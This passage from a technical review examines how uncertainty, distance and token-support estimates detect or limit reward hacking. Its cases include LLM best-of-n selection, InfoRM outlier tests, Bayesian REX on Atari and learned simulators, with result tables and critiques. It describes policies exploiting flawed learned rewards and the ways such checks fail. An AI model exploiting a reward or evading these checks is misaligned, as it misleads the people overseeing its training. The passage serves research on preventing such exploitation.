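| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

Caution raised accuracy at 512 samples on GSM8K, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard. On GSM8K, the distance alone accounted for 8.8 of the 9.6 points gained, and adding the reward contributed only 0.8. On the other two sets, adding the reward made the results worse.

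The choice of target network mattered a lot. With a random target, as in the original method, accuracy on GSM8K at 512 samples did not exceed 74.9% at any weight, compared with 81.0% with the reward model's features as the target. A random network's features may be unrelated to what makes an answer good or bad.

The predictor also has to be somewhat inaccurate. Larger predictors, which copied the reward model's architecture, had about half the reconstruction error of simpler ones (0.127 against 0.242 to 0.281) but gave lower final accuracy (78.4 to 80.2% against 81.3 to 82.2%). Yu and colleagues explain that a very capable predictor also reproduces the features of unusual responses, so its error no longer distinguishes them from familiar ones. Developers therefore can't use the training loss to choose a predictor.

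### Typical answers and correct answers

On BigBench-Hard, the response that the reward model scored highest out of 512 was correct only 1.7% of the time. Accuracy had reached 17.3% with fewer responses to choose from, so the highest scores must have gone disproportionately to wrong answers. Yu and colleagues attribute this to superficial signs of quality, such as long explanations, which affect the scores more when the questions are harder than those in the reward model's training data.

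The distance penalty reduces this problem for individual responses, but it doesn't show that the reward model has failed on the whole set of questions, so a weight that works well on GSM8K can still give a harmful reward too much influence elsewhere. The average distance might help, because a much higher average on BigBench-Hard than on GSM8K would give a developer a reason to distrust the reward before seeing any correct answers.

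Some of the improvement seems to come from formatting. The instructions asked for the final answer after four hash signs. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution without the hash signs first among 1,000 responses, and the combined score moved it to 996th. On another problem, a short, correct solution in the right format rose from 976th to first. They also note that most responses to easier problems contain the correct answer, and that the distance alone helps by filtering out responses in the wrong format. This implies that some correct answers were counted as wrong because of their format.

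Format could also explain much of the 1.7%. Many BigBench-Hard questions have only a few possible answers, so random guessing would do far better than that. Regrading the chosen responses while ignoring format would show how often caution leads to a response with better reasoning, rather than one that merely includes the hash signs.

Familiar formatting helps when the task requires it, but typicality can't replace quality in general. Selecting the most typical response works when the policy's usual answer is good, but if the policy usually makes the same mistake on a question, that response will contain the mistake. If the policy has even a 1% chance of answering correctly, 512 samples will include at least one correct answer 99.4% of the time, but a preference for typical responses doesn't help a selector find it.

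Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats best-of-n sampling in a simplified linear setting, but their assumptions rule out this difficulty. They assume that the learned reward is correct along familiar directions in feature space and that the true reward does not depend on unfamiliar directions, so an unfamiliar feature can never make a response better. If the learned reward's error varies as much between responses as the true reward does, ordinary best-of-n sampling loses 29% of the achievable quality, however large n is. Caution's loss does not grow with n, so it becomes negligible relative to the achievable quality as n increases.

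### Outliers in compressed features

Like last-layer uncertainty, a measure of distance depends on the features that represent a response. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model, InfoRM, designed to keep only features that matter to people. InfoRM turns each response into a short list of numbers, adds random noise to them, and computes the reward from the result. It is trained to predict human choices accurately, with a penalty for each number that carries information about the response. The penalty discourages the model from encoding properties that don't help predict those choices.

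They then measure how far a response's features s lie from those of the policy's starting point, a model trained on example conversations. If the starting model's responses have mean features μ and covariance Σ, the distance is

D = √((s − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(s − μ))

The Mahalanobis distance measures each deviation relative to the usual variation in that direction. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a one-unit shift gives a distance of 1 in the first feature and 10 in the second.

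If the features are normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, so each response can be given a p-value. With two features, p falls below 0.01 when D exceeds about 3.03. Miao and colleagues flag every response with p below 0.01 and track the share of flagged responses during training. That share should start at about 1%, so a rise well above 1% is a warning sign.

The experiments covered policies built on four language models, with prompts from 15 datasets. GPT-4 labeled the responses that showed common patterns of reward hacking, and these had much larger distances than the policies' other outputs. Because the labels covered known patterns, such as excessive caution, the result doesn't show how well the test would find new ones. The outliers did not appear in the features of standard reward models, so a developer can't simply apply the same test to an existing one.

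Miao and colleagues also subtracted a multiple of D from the reward during reinforcement learning. The table shows how GPT-4 judged their policies against policies trained on the lowest score from an ensemble of standard reward models, using prompts that ask for help. Each entry gives the percentages of wins and losses, and the rest are ties.

| Policy | InfoRM alone against the ensemble | InfoRM with distance penalty against the ensemble | With penalty against without |
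|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 44.0 / 17.7 | 45.5 / 16.7 | 28.2 / 24.2 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 55.5 / 16.0 | 61.9 / 14.3 | 31.5 / 19.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 46.2 / 17.6 | 50.2 / 16.3 | 31.5 / 28.1 |

Most of the lead over the ensemble remains without the distance penalty, so it comes from InfoRM itself. The penalty helped more on prompts that test harmlessness, where the Llama policy trained with it won 39.2% of comparisons and lost 16.3% against the one trained without it. A fairer comparison of distance and disagreement would use an ensemble of InfoRM models.

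### Tokens that the data supports

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measure the familiarity of each token (a word or part of a word). Their reward model keeps the language model's original output layer, which predicts the next token, and adds a new layer that scores responses. From the same set of comparisons, the model learns both to predict the next token of each response and to tell which responses people prefer. A token counts as supported if the model predicts it with a probability above 0.0001, based on the prompt and the response so far.

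During reinforcement learning, a separate network estimates the value of each token, which is the reward the policy can expect after choosing it. Dai and colleagues set the value of every unsupported token to −15, lower than any real reward, and don't directly change the values of supported tokens. Once the policy learns to avoid unsupported tokens, the ranking among supported ones is the same as without the penalty. Subtracting an uncertainty estimate from every response's reward can change that ranking.

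Dai and colleagues made the most direct comparison of distance and error. In three runs of ordinary PPO, they collected the policy's responses and paired each with one from the starting policy. They checked how often the learned reward and the gold reward were higher for the same response in a pair.

| Run | Accuracy, only supported tokens | Accuracy, at least one unsupported token |
|---|---|---|
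| 1 | 75.9% | 58.1% |
| 2 | 71.6% | 62.3% |
| 3 | 74.8% | 59.0% |

The reward model is clearly less reliable on unsupported responses, but it still does better than chance on them. If half of the pairs in the first run were unsupported, flagging those pairs would catch 63% of all errors, but 58% of the flags would be false alarms. The other 37% of errors would be missed because they involve only supported tokens.

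The gap may also have causes other than missing support. Unsupported responses became more common later in training, when the policy had been exploiting the reward for longer. Comparing supported and unsupported responses from the same stage of training would separate the two effects. Length also matters, because longer responses are more likely to contain a token below the threshold. If 0.2% of the tokens in good responses fell below it, a 300-token response would have a 45% chance of containing at least one.

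In a simulation where an 8-billion-parameter model supplied the gold reward, the method reached a higher gold reward than any alternative at each of three reward model sizes. The alternatives included four-member ensembles scored by their minimum or by their mean minus a variance penalty, and most of the alternatives still overoptimized. Thresholds from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ worked well, but 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ slowed improvement.

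Dai and colleagues also trained policies without a gold model and had GPT-4o judge the results. Their method's final policy beat the starting policy 61.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% for the policy trained on the ensemble's minimum and 46.8% for ordinary PPO. In a direct comparison, it beat the ensemble-trained policy 56.8% of the time.

In the simulation, the ensemble members differed only in their random seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues had found that such ensembles resist overoptimization less well than ensembles whose members were pretrained separately, so the result shows an advantage over a fairly weak kind of ensemble. Yu and colleagues tested Caution against other ways of using a single reward model to choose among samples, not against an ensemble.

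### Limiting the whole distribution

An optimizer can limit how far the policy's overall distribution moves instead of penalizing individual responses. The KL penalty already does this, but Dai and colleagues found that it poorly matches the region where the learned reward is reliable. Policies trained with a KL penalty began to lose gold reward at KL divergences where policies trained with Dai and colleagues' method were still improving. The comparisons cover some responses far from the starting policy better than others much closer to it.

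*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses the chi-squared divergence instead. Yu and colleagues describe its method as using rejection sampling to choose among responses while keeping this divergence from the starting policy small. The divergence is the average of (w − 1)² over the starting policy's responses, where w is a response's new probability divided by its original probability.

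A short inequality shows why limiting this quantity helps. The reward's average error under the new distribution is the average of w times the error under the old one. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most

ε√(1 + χ²)

where ε is the root-mean-square error on the starting policy's responses and χ² is the divergence. For ordinary best-of-n sampling, 1 + χ² is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2. With 512 samples, the winner could therefore be overrated by as much as 16ε on average. The bound for sub-Gaussian errors with the same spread would be only about 3.5ε, but the chi-squared bound needs no assumption that extreme errors are rare.

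The chi-squared penalty also makes the policy less sensitive to an inflated reward. Under the best policy, a response's probability is zero below a reward cutoff and rises linearly with reward above that cutoff, rather than exponentially as with a KL penalty.

Huang and colleagues prove that their method is optimal if all one knows about the learned reward is that its average squared error is small on the starting policy's responses. Yu and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with Huang's, argue that the method is too conservative in practice. It improved steadily with more samples, but for most models it struggled to beat best-of-n sampling with a well-chosen n. The divergence depends only on how much each probability changes, so making a rare, excellent answer 100 times more common adds as much to it as doing the same for equally rare gibberish. Caution can treat the two differently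 if their features differ.

### Good but unfamiliar, bad but familiar

The padding example shows how distance can penalize the best answer. Suppose the policy covers six relevant points in one clear paragraph. The predictor's error is proportional to (a − b)², so this answer gets the same penalty as six paragraphs that together make one point, although its true reward is six times as high.

Behavior-supported regularization has the same limitation, but it is stricter because it avoids unsupported tokens no matter how high their learned reward is. Dai and colleagues prove that it converges to the best policy among those that use only supported tokens. A correct technical term or an unusual but better proof might require unsupported ones.

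Bad answers can also resemble the training data, and InfoRM's compression sometimes makes this more likely. When the number of points always matches the number of paragraphs in the comparisons, encoding both numbers predicts choices no better than encoding one, and it increases InfoRM's compression penalty. If InfoRM keeps only the number of paragraphs, a padded six-paragraph answer has the same features as one that makes six points. The padded answer will then look unusual only if six-paragraph answers are rare in general.

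Biased labels cause the same problem even when no features are lost. Fein and colleagues found that reward models preferred wrong answers that did not express uncertainty. If the training data is full of confident answers, a confident wrong answer will be typical by any of these measures.

A policy optimized against a distance penalty will tend to find such responses, and reinforcement learning searches harder for them than best-of-n sampling does. The reinforcement learning experiments with InfoRM and behavior-supported regularization are therefore harder tests than the best-of-n test of the caution method.

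### Distance from which data?

The methods also differ in the data they use to define what is familiar, and only behavior-supported regularization uses the responses that people or a gold model compared.

| Method | Distance from | Measured in |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | The policy's own answers to GSM8K training questions | Internal features of the reward model |
| InfoRM's outlier test | The starting policy's responses | Compressed features of the reward model |
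| Behavior-supported regularization | Responses in the reward model's training comparisons | Next-token probabilities |
| Distribution-level pessimism | The starting policy's distribution | Response probabilities |

Yu and colleagues use the policy's responses as a substitute for the reward model's training data. This needs only prompts, not labels, but it can cause errors in both directions. If the policy already pads a tenth of its answers, the predictor learns to reproduce the features of padded answers and stops flagging them, even if the reward model was never trained on one. The predictor will also flag a kind of answer that people compared thousands of times if the policy rarely writes it.

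The theory behind caution avoids this mismatch by assuming that the predictor's training data contain no variation in the directions where the reward is wrong. But in the experiments, the predictor learned from samples of the same policy that later produced the candidates. Miao and colleagues' reference responses also differ from the labeled ones, because their reward model learned from Anthropic's comparisons while the starting policy learned from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations.

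Even distance from the right data doesn't measure whether the comparisons determine a score. If the two answers in each comparison always have the same number of citations, an answer with eight citations can be close to the training data even though no comparison shows how citations should affect the score. As in the earlier two-feature case, last-layer uncertainty could reveal this gap when distance can't.

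## Do the estimates work for demonstrations and control tasks?

Demonstrations leave more of a reward undetermined than comparisons do. A comparison includes a worse response alongside a better one, but a demonstration shows only what the demonstrator did. Estimating how bad the alternatives would have been requires an assumption about why the demonstrator avoided them. Control tasks add a second problem, because a policy's success also depends on how the environment reacts, and a learned model of the environment can be wrong too.

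### Inferring a reward from good behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behavior is good. Many functions qualify, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all behavior equally good.

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning narrows the choice of reward by assuming that demonstrators choose better actions more often. The probability of choosing action a is proportional to e^(βQ(a)), where Q(a) is the total reward from taking a and acting optimally afterward, and β measures how reliably the demonstrator picks good actions. If the reward is zero everywhere, all actions are equally likely, so a zero reward explains skilled demonstrations poorly.

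Demonstrations can still leave the size of a penalty very uncertain. Suppose a person carries a full cup across a room 20 times, always taking a careful route instead of one that spills the drink, and β is 1. If a spill loses 5 points, the chance of 20 careful choices is 87%. If it loses 50 points, the chance is almost 100%. The demonstrations are therefore only 1.14 times as likely under the larger penalty. Suppose a robot then has to choose between spilling the drink and a delay that loses 10 points. It should spill the drink if a spill loses 5 points and accept the delay if a spill loses 50. Another 20 careful trips would hardly help it decide, but one trip on which the person accepted a spill to avoid some other loss could help a lot.

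The method is also slow, because finding Q for a candidate reward requires working out the best policy for that reward. For an Atari game, that takes more than ten hours of training per candidate.

### Ranked demonstrations

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduces Bayesian REX, which avoids solving for the best policy by learning from ranked demonstrations. The method adds up the learned reward over each demonstration and applies the Bradley-Terry model to the totals. For each of five Atari games, the researchers ranked 12 demonstrations of mediocre play by true game score, which gave them 66 pairs.

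A neural network first learns to turn each game screen into 64 features. It trains on predicting the rankings and on tasks that need no labels, such as predicting the next screen or how far apart in time two screens are. Brown and colleagues then fit a Bayesian last layer to these features. Drawing 100,000 samples of its weights by Markov chain Monte Carlo takes about five minutes on a laptop.

To evaluate a policy, they add up its features over an average game and multiply the totals by each sampled set of weights. This gives one predicted return per sample. The mean of these returns is the ordinary estimate, and the 5th percentile, which 95% of them exceed, is a cautious one.

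Twelve recordings have at most 11 independent differences between them, so the rankings can constrain at most 11 of the 64 directions in which the weights could vary. In the other 53, the spread of the samples comes from the prior and from fixing the overall size of the weights. A policy whose features differ from the recordings in those directions should therefore get a wide range of predicted returns.

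Policies trained on the mean of the sampled rewards beat the best recording in all five games. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to destroy bricks, the policy scored 391 on average, while the best recording scored 32.

### Does the cautious estimate expose bad policies?

Better players survive longer, so a reward model can learn to give a small reward for every step of play. Brown and colleagues tested for this with a policy that does nothing. In the space shooter Beam Rider, it survives until the emulator stops the game, and in Breakout it never releases the ball. They compared this do-nothing policy with policies partly trained on the true score and, in Breakout, with a policy trained on the most probable learned reward.

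| Game | Policy | Mean predicted return | 5th percentile | True score | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Best partly trained | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 | 2,965 |
| Beam Rider | Does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557 | 0 | 99,994 |
| Breakout | Best partly trained | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 | 1,021 |
| Breakout | Does nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 7,000 |
| Breakout | Trained on learned reward | 98.2 | −370 | 401 | 8,780 |

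In both games, doing nothing ranks above the best partly trained policy by the mean but below it by the 5th percentile. This is evidence that looking at the lower tail can reveal an exploit that the mean does not show.

In Beam Rider, though, much of the warning comes from the length of the game. The same weights apply at every step, so the effect of an error in them on the total reward grows in proportion to the number of steps. The best partly trained policy has a gap of 26.1 between its mean and its 5th percentile, or 0.0088 per step. At that rate, a game of 99,994 steps would have a 5th percentile of about −780. The do-nothing policy's uncertainty per step is only about twice as high.

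The Breakout results are less encouraging. The policy with by far the highest score has the lowest 5th percentile, so a developer who trusted that number would reject a policy that scores 401 in favor of one that scores 41. Brown and colleagues suggest that the recordings never showed the upper layers of bricks being hit, so they could not rule out that only the lower layers should be hit. The uncertainty about the policy was therefore justified, even though it played well. Doing nothing had less uncertainty per step than the best partly trained policy, perhaps because every game begins with the ball unreleased.

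Brown and colleagues corrected both errors by adding one recording of each policy to the original 12. They ranked the good policy's recording above the originals and the recording of doing nothing below them, then sampled the weights again. The 5th percentile rose to 289 for the good policy and fell to −13.5 for doing nothing.

They also recorded people playing in deliberately bad ways. In one Beam Rider game, the player moved and fired but avoided hitting enemies. The 5th percentile ranked all four Beam Rider recordings correctly, but so did the mean. The gap between the two was nearly constant within each game, at 5.8 to 6.6 points in Beam Rider and 351 to 363 points in the racing game Enduro. The uncertainty estimate therefore contributed almost nothing to these rankings.

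Brown and colleagues wrote the do-nothing policy themselves, and their players knew what they were imitating, so none of these exploits came from optimization. The experiments show that the lower tail can detect a suspected exploit, but they do not test whether it would detect one that a policy finds while training against the lower tail.

### Datasets that hide a bad reward

Good performance on a control task may be weak evidence about the learned reward. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) demonstrated this for offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy entirely on recorded behavior. Shin, Dragan and Brown replaced every reward in the recordings with the same constant or with zero, then trained policies as usual.

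| Task and recordings | True reward | Constant reward | Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot, expert data | 572 | 617 | 428 |
| Running robot, medium-quality data | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 |
| Maze, trips to random goals | 135 | 31 | 35 |

On 12 of 17 tasks, training with uninformative rewards lost less than a fifth of the achievable gain, by Shin and colleagues' measure. This happens because the training algorithm imitates the recorded actions and gives more weight to those that turned out better than expected. If all rewards are zero, all weights are equal and the policy copies the recordings, which works well when the recordings come from experts.

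A reward model could therefore be badly wrong on such a task without causing harm, and even a perfect uncertainty estimate would not help. The maze is a better test because its recorded trips lead to many different goals, so the policy needs the reward to determine which ones to copy.

Shin and colleagues compared ensembles and dropout on the five tasks where the reward mattered most. They used each method to choose which pairs of recorded segments to label next, and a simulated annotator labeled the pairs by true reward. They measured disagreement as p(1 − p), where p is the share of ensemble members (or dropout samples) that prefer the first segment. Arbitrary constants in the learned rewards don't affect this measure. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100.

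| Task | Random choice | Ensemble disagreement | Dropout disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 88.0 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 52.6 |
| Running robot, random data | 96.1 | 113.7 | 84.4 |
| Traffic merging | 110.1 | 89.0 | 86.2 |
| Robot in a kitchen | 79.6 | 105.0 | 48.5 |

In Shin and colleagues' results, the ensemble beat dropout on all five tasks and beat random choice on all but the traffic task, although they write that it beat random choice on all five. Dropout beat random choice only in the small maze. Each figure is an average of three runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

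Zhou and Biyik's later experiments, which also used networks without pretraining, showed the same pattern. Shin and colleagues found that different seeds were enough to make ensembles of such networks diverse. But choosing useful questions is easier than detecting errors under optimization, because an uninformative question wastes one label, while a missed error can determine the policy's main behavior.

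Shin and colleagues also designed tasks that are never completed in the recordings. From 1,000 random recordings of a cart with a pole attached, they trained a policy to keep the pole balanced and in view. It succeeded for an average of 111 of 200 steps, compared with 23 in the recordings. Copying the recordings could not have achieved this, so the learned reward must have contributed useful information.

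### Uncertain rewards and uncertain dynamics

Many offline methods train the policy inside a learned simulator, a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. *CLARE* (2023) applies this approach to inverse reinforcement learning and combines the simulator with conservative reward learning. Such methods can overestimate how well a policy performs for two separate reasons.

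Suppose the simulator predicts that a robot's grip will succeed 90% of the time, and the learned reward for success is 10, so the estimated expected reward is 9. If the true success rate is 50% and the true reward is 6, the true expected reward is 3. Correcting only the simulator would lower the estimate to 5, and correcting only the reward model would lower it to 5.4.

An ensemble of simulators measures uncertainty about the success rate. Its members could make identical predictions about what the robot will do even if the reward is completely wrong. More unlabeled recordings would improve the simulators but would not show which outcomes people want.

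In inverse reinforcement learning, an error in the simulator can also cause an error in the reward. Suppose a demonstrator takes a long way around a table because the direct path is blocked, but the simulator predicts that the direct path is open. The long route then looks like a preference, and the method may learn a reward for staying away from the table. If every simulator in an ensemble makes the same wrong prediction, all the inferred rewards may contain this error.

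Penalizing disagreement between simulators therefore doesn't replace penalizing uncertainty about the reward. Two studies from 2026 show that disagreement is a limited measure even of the simulator's own errors.

### Simulators that drift toward the familiar

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, studied simulators that learn from camera images. Each simulator compresses the images it has received into a list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how this state will change. Berger and colleagues trained them on four simulated control tasks, with five runs each. They also trained five additional networks to predict the next latent state, and used the disagreement between these networks as the uncertainty estimate. To compare each 50-step forecast with the result of the same actions in the task itself, they trained a decoder to recover body positions from the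 latent state.

Forecasts that started from familiar states became steadily less accurate, while disagreement stayed low. When they started from unfamiliar states, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the same low level, even though the forecasts remained wrong.

Berger and colleagues attribute this to a pull toward latent states that are common in the training data. A simulator might predict that a stumbling robot quickly returns to its normal stride. The five networks were trained on many examples of that stride, so their predictions of what happens next agree, even though the real robot has fallen. Part of the evidence for this pull comes from two-dimensional plots of the forecasts, which Berger and colleagues describe as observations rather than definitive findings.

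The forecasts also predicted too much reward on average. A trained policy spends much of its time in rewarding states, so the familiar states were often rewarding. An ensemble of reward models applied to these forecasts might not flag the error either, because it would score the familiar stride instead of the fall.

### The right order but the wrong size

In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) tested a published simulator of a four-legged robot. The simulator learns from joint and body measurements instead of images. During policy training, it subtracts the disagreement between five predictors from the reward. Each predictor shares 89% of its parameters with the others.

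Disagreement ranked the errors very well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90 over forecasts of up to 100 steps. It did better than assuming that later predictions are worse. But it was far too small. Only 4.6% of errors fell within one standard deviation, compared with the 68% expected if the spread were calibrated and the errors normally distributed.

One cause was that the simulator averages the five predictors' outputs after each step and gives all five that average as the next input, so their differences never accumulate over a long forecast. When Singh let each predictor continue from its own output, coverage rose to 33%.

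Singh also rebuilt the simulator and compared a shared network with five separately trained ones. The last column of the table uses forecasts in which each member continues from its own output. A calibrated ensemble would have values of 1 and 68%.

| Ensemble | Test trajectories | Squared error relative to squared spread, one step | Errors within one standard deviation, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
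| Published, shared network | 20 | 174 | 33% |
| Rebuilt, shared network | 4 | 7.6 | 46% |
| Rebuilt, separate networks | 4 | 2.6 | 60% |

Separate networks helped, but they remained overconfident even when predicting only one step ahead. In a larger test of 20 trajectories, coverage was 48% for three separate networks and 42% for five predictors with a shared network. Independence may not explain the whole difference, because the five separate networks also had 3.5 times as many parameters as the shared one.

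A larger penalty weight would correct the spread only if the spread were too small by the same factor at every step. For the published simulator, the factor was 6.6 at one step and 31 at 100 steps, so a weight that is right for the first step would make the penalty almost five times too small at the hundredth.

Singh therefore fitted a separate factor for each forecast length on nine recorded episodes and tested the factors on the tenth. This restored coverage at one standard deviation. At two standard deviations and 100 steps, coverage was still 84% instead of 95%, because large errors were more common than under a normal distribution. Results on episodes that the simulator had never seen were mixed. All the data came from one robot walking with one gait. Singh trained no policy, so the harm from this overconfidence is unknown.

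### From simulators to reward models

The correlation of 0.90 is not a reason to expect more from reward models, where Gleave and Irving found at most 0.36. A simulator trains directly on the quantity it has to predict, because a recording contains the correct next state for every step, while a reward model has to infer scores from a log of choices. A simulator's errors also build up over a long forecast, and disagreement can partly track that growth. A model that scores a finished response once has no such buildup to track.

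The results about shared networks carry over more directly. Reward heads that use the same features can disagree only about how to use them, like the robot's predictors. Separate training increases the disagreement, but not enough, which fits what Eisenstein and colleagues found for separately pretrained reward models.

The growth of errors with forecast length matters for methods like Bayesian REX that add up rewards over thousands of steps. Singh's correction would be harder to apply there because it needs known errors to fit its factors. For a reward model, these would have to come from new human judgments or some other trusted measure.

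### Discounting rewards by uncertainty

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* reports some of the largest improvements from an uncertainty estimate in control tasks. It trains five estimates of each action's value, meaning the total reward that should follow, and also measures the spread of ratings from three simulated annotators. With the settings used in the experiments, an action's score is

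average value / (1 + spread of values + spread of ratings)

In the main experiments, an agent moves around a grid with a goal worth 10 points and traps that wrongly give 4. Over the last 100 training episodes on a 10-by-10 grid, the agent entered traps about 4,290 times with the standard learning algorithm and 274 times with the discounting method, a reduction of 93.6%. Elsewhere the paper reports only 10 visits for its method with the same grid size and number of episodes, without explaining the difference.

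Avoiding traps is only part of the task. The discounting agent's average reward on this grid was 1.23 per episode. Its trap visits alone should have added about 11 points, and the penalty of 0.1 per step can subtract at most 8. Given the stated rewards, the agent can hardly ever have reached the goal.

Another headline result is inconsistent with the paper's own figures. The paper defines the alignment gap as the absolute difference between observed and true return, and reports that discounting reduced it from 77.6 to 3.2. But the average returns it reports with discounting are 9.1 and −4.0, which differ by 13.1. Averaging the gap over runs could not give a smaller number. With a gap of 13.1, the reduction would be 83% instead of the reported 95.9%.

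The method assumes that uncertainty bounds the reward's error. This assumption fails when all the estimates share an error, and the grid experiments cannot test it because the simulation builds it in. The third annotator's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.0 in traps and 0.2 elsewhere, which raises the typical spread between the three annotators from about 0.2 to 0.6 where the reward is wrong. According to the appendix, each annotator's ratings average to the true reward, so the agent could have avoided the traps by using the mean of the three ratings. The main text, however, describes one annotator as partly deceived by the traps.

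The version without annotators is more informative. Average trap visits fell from 16.2 to 4 with the value estimates alone, to 9 with the annotators alone, and to about zero with both. Estimating the spreads without discounting hardly helped. So discounting for disagreement between value estimates reduced exploitation, even though all five learned from the same faulty reward. This may be because the discount kept the agent away from the traps early on, before the estimates had enough experience to agree.

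For two simulated walking robots, the paper treats returns far above a reference level as evidence of exploitation. For one robot, that level was 110. Ordinary algorithms reached about 350, while the discounting method stayed near 110. An agent that learned more slowly could also have stayed near 110, so this result needs an independent check of how the robots moved.

Dividing by uncertainty also causes trouble with rewards learned from comparisons, which have no natural zero. Suppose one response has a reward of 2 and a total spread of 1, and another has a reward of 1.5 and a spread of 0.1. Dividing each reward by one plus its spread gives scores of 1.0 and 1.36, so the more certain response wins. Subtracting 3 from both rewards leaves every predicted preference unchanged, but the scores become −0.5 and −1.36, and the less certain response wins. Division moves negative rewards toward zero,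 so more uncertainty raises their scores. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty doesn't have this problem.

A harder test of the method would have all three annotators consistently overrate the traps. Their ratings would then agree, so the only warning sign would be disagreement among the value estimates, and that should also fade as the agent gains experience of the traps.
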